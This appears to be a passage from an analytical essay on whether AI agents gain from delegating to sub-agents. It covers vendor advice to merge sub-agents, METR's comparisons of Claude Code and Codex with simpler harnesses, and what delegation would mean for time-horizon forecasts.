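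If a lead agent could work out for itself how to divide a task well, *C* would be close to zero. Delegation could then spread across an organisation's tasks as soon as it switched to a model that could do this. This is the strongest reason to expect training to matter more than published advice.

There is little evidence that the skill transfers so well. Lattimer and colleagues describe current practice as trial and error, with people adjusting a team by hand between runs. Kim and colleagues' equation for choosing an arrangement failed on web research when the models changed. A lead agent that has practised mostly on search and arithmetic may still divide the work on a legal dispute badly, and that error would be harder to notice than one in search or arithmetic.

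### The advice to use fewer sub-agents

Some AI companies were advising customers to remove sub-agents while adding them to their own products. In January 2026, Anthropic warned that people often used teams of agents for work that one agent would do better. In October, it published *Building agents* (2026), which gives detailed advice on merging unnecessary sub-agents into one main agent.

Many of Anthropic's business customers had given each department or type of problem its own sub-agent, so that the system resembled the company's organisation chart. Anthropic instead recommends one agent with "skills", sets of instructions that it loads only when needed. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design often produced better results than a team of sub-agents or one enormous prompt, and often cost less and responded faster. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs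 ab*, adds that one customer measured it at about twice the speed of its earlier team of sub-agents. The article also notes that each department tested its own sub-agent, but nobody tested the combined result.

Other companies had reached similar conclusions. Anthropic's design for a shopping assistant, published in September, uses a single agent because the customer's budget, preferences and basket belong to one conversation. As 智东西 explains, passing that information between agents would use tokens, take time and lose some detail. *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, reports that Sierra, which helps businesses build agents, merged its separate internal agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales into one. With separate agents, employees had to work out which one to ask, and tasks that involved several departments lost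 their context.

The essay also explains why copying a company's structure is a mistake. People specialise because nobody has the time or ability to learn every job. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so calling one a tester and another a designer adds handovers but no expertise.

Neubig made this argument for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, before the recent advice, in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, when GPT-4o was still a leading model. If a system uses separate agents to find a bug, edit the code and verify the fix, it works well only on problems that fit that sequence. If the verifier needs to search the code, for example, it may not have the tools. Neubig proposed giving one agent general tools and all the instructions, and expected better models to handle the longer prompt.

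This advice could mean that delegation is losing its value, but it would also make sense if efficient delegation were spreading, because an efficient lead starts a sub-agent only when the benefit outweighs the coordination it requires. Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when a growing context measurably harms performance, when several tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. In theory, delegation should help most in the first two cases. The sub-agents Anthropic recommends removing are mostly planners, routers that pass a request to the right specialist, and the specialists themselves, none of which need to divide any work.

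Anthropic supplies a kit that examines a customer's agent, compares alternatives and checks the result, so the customer doesn't have to find the better design alone. The advice is somewhat more credible because Anthropic sells tokens and would earn less from a customer who followed it. Still, the comparisons come from Anthropic, which doesn't name the customers.

Zhang's results favour the less optimistic interpretation for programming, since the gain from sub-agents shrank when the model improved. Martin also argues that newer models do best with less added structure than older ones, but illustrates this with a conceptual drawing rather than measurements. Telling the two interpretations apart requires knowing what happens to long, divisible tasks. If companies remove sub-agents from customer service but use more of them to search code or check proofs, efficient delegation is spreading, whereas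 if companies remove sub-agents everywhere, single agents are making delegation unnecessary.

### Consequences for forecasts

Forecasters often extrapolate from the performance of successive models. If delegation spreads quickly, it could make these forecasts less accurate, because a new harness can make an already released model more capable. A large improvement might then arrive between model releases and reach most users within weeks.

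One of the most widely used trends is METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR (2026) points out that this describes how much serial human labour the AI can replace, not how long it can work alone.

According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the horizon for software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or about every seven months. If deployed teams could handle tasks *g* times as long as the agents METR tests, they would be ahead of the measured trend by

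7 months × log₂(*g*)

A doubling would put them 7 months ahead, a tripling 11 months and a tenfold gain almost two years.

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that such a gap already existed in 2025. Software engineers saw a dramatic improvement between April and December, and the essay attributes much of it to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models. It claims METR's chart missed this because METR didn't test models inside those products.

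METR had tried both products several times, and it tried them again in February 2026. Its usual harnesses are ReAct, a simple loop of one action after another, and Triframe, which contains sub-agents. Before each action in Triframe, one sub-agent gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. METR's results therefore don't all come from single agents. But Triframe repeats and compares work on a single step, which is closer to repeated sampling than to dividing a task.

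METR (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. To allow for chance, it recalculated the time horizons many times from randomly redrawn sets of results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Claude Code could start sub-agents at any point, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the delegation built into it early in 2026 added little on METR's tasks. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result, because the time horizon barely changed when METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million.

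The test can't rule out a gap for much larger teams or for models that have since been trained to delegate. The 1,000 agents in the Fermat run wrote 2 billion tokens, not counting the tokens they read. That is more than 60 times METR's largest budget for Claude Code. METR also notes that people usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, while its tests run without human input. Its mix of tasks also differs from ordinary work, and may include fewer tasks that can be divided well among agents.

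A moderate gain from delegation would be hard to detect in time-horizon estimates. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, so even if a team of agents doubled the horizon, the gain could easily go undetected. The problem has continued with later models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

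Forecasts can prove wrong within months even without a change in how agents work together. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. An equally sudden rise in the future would not by itself show that delegation caused it.

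Forecasters would also need to know whether a gain from delegation happened once or would keep growing. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months, and in one of those periods a new harness also triples it, for a sixfold rise. A forecaster who extrapolates that rise will expect the horizon to grow 36-fold over the following year. If the harness's gain was a one-off and the old trend resumes, it will grow only fourfold, and the forecast will be nine times too high. A forecaster who tests only single agents will underestimate deployed systems by a factor of three. This underestimate would shrink if developers trained single agents to do what the teams had done, as seems to have happened with checking in Zhang's experiments.
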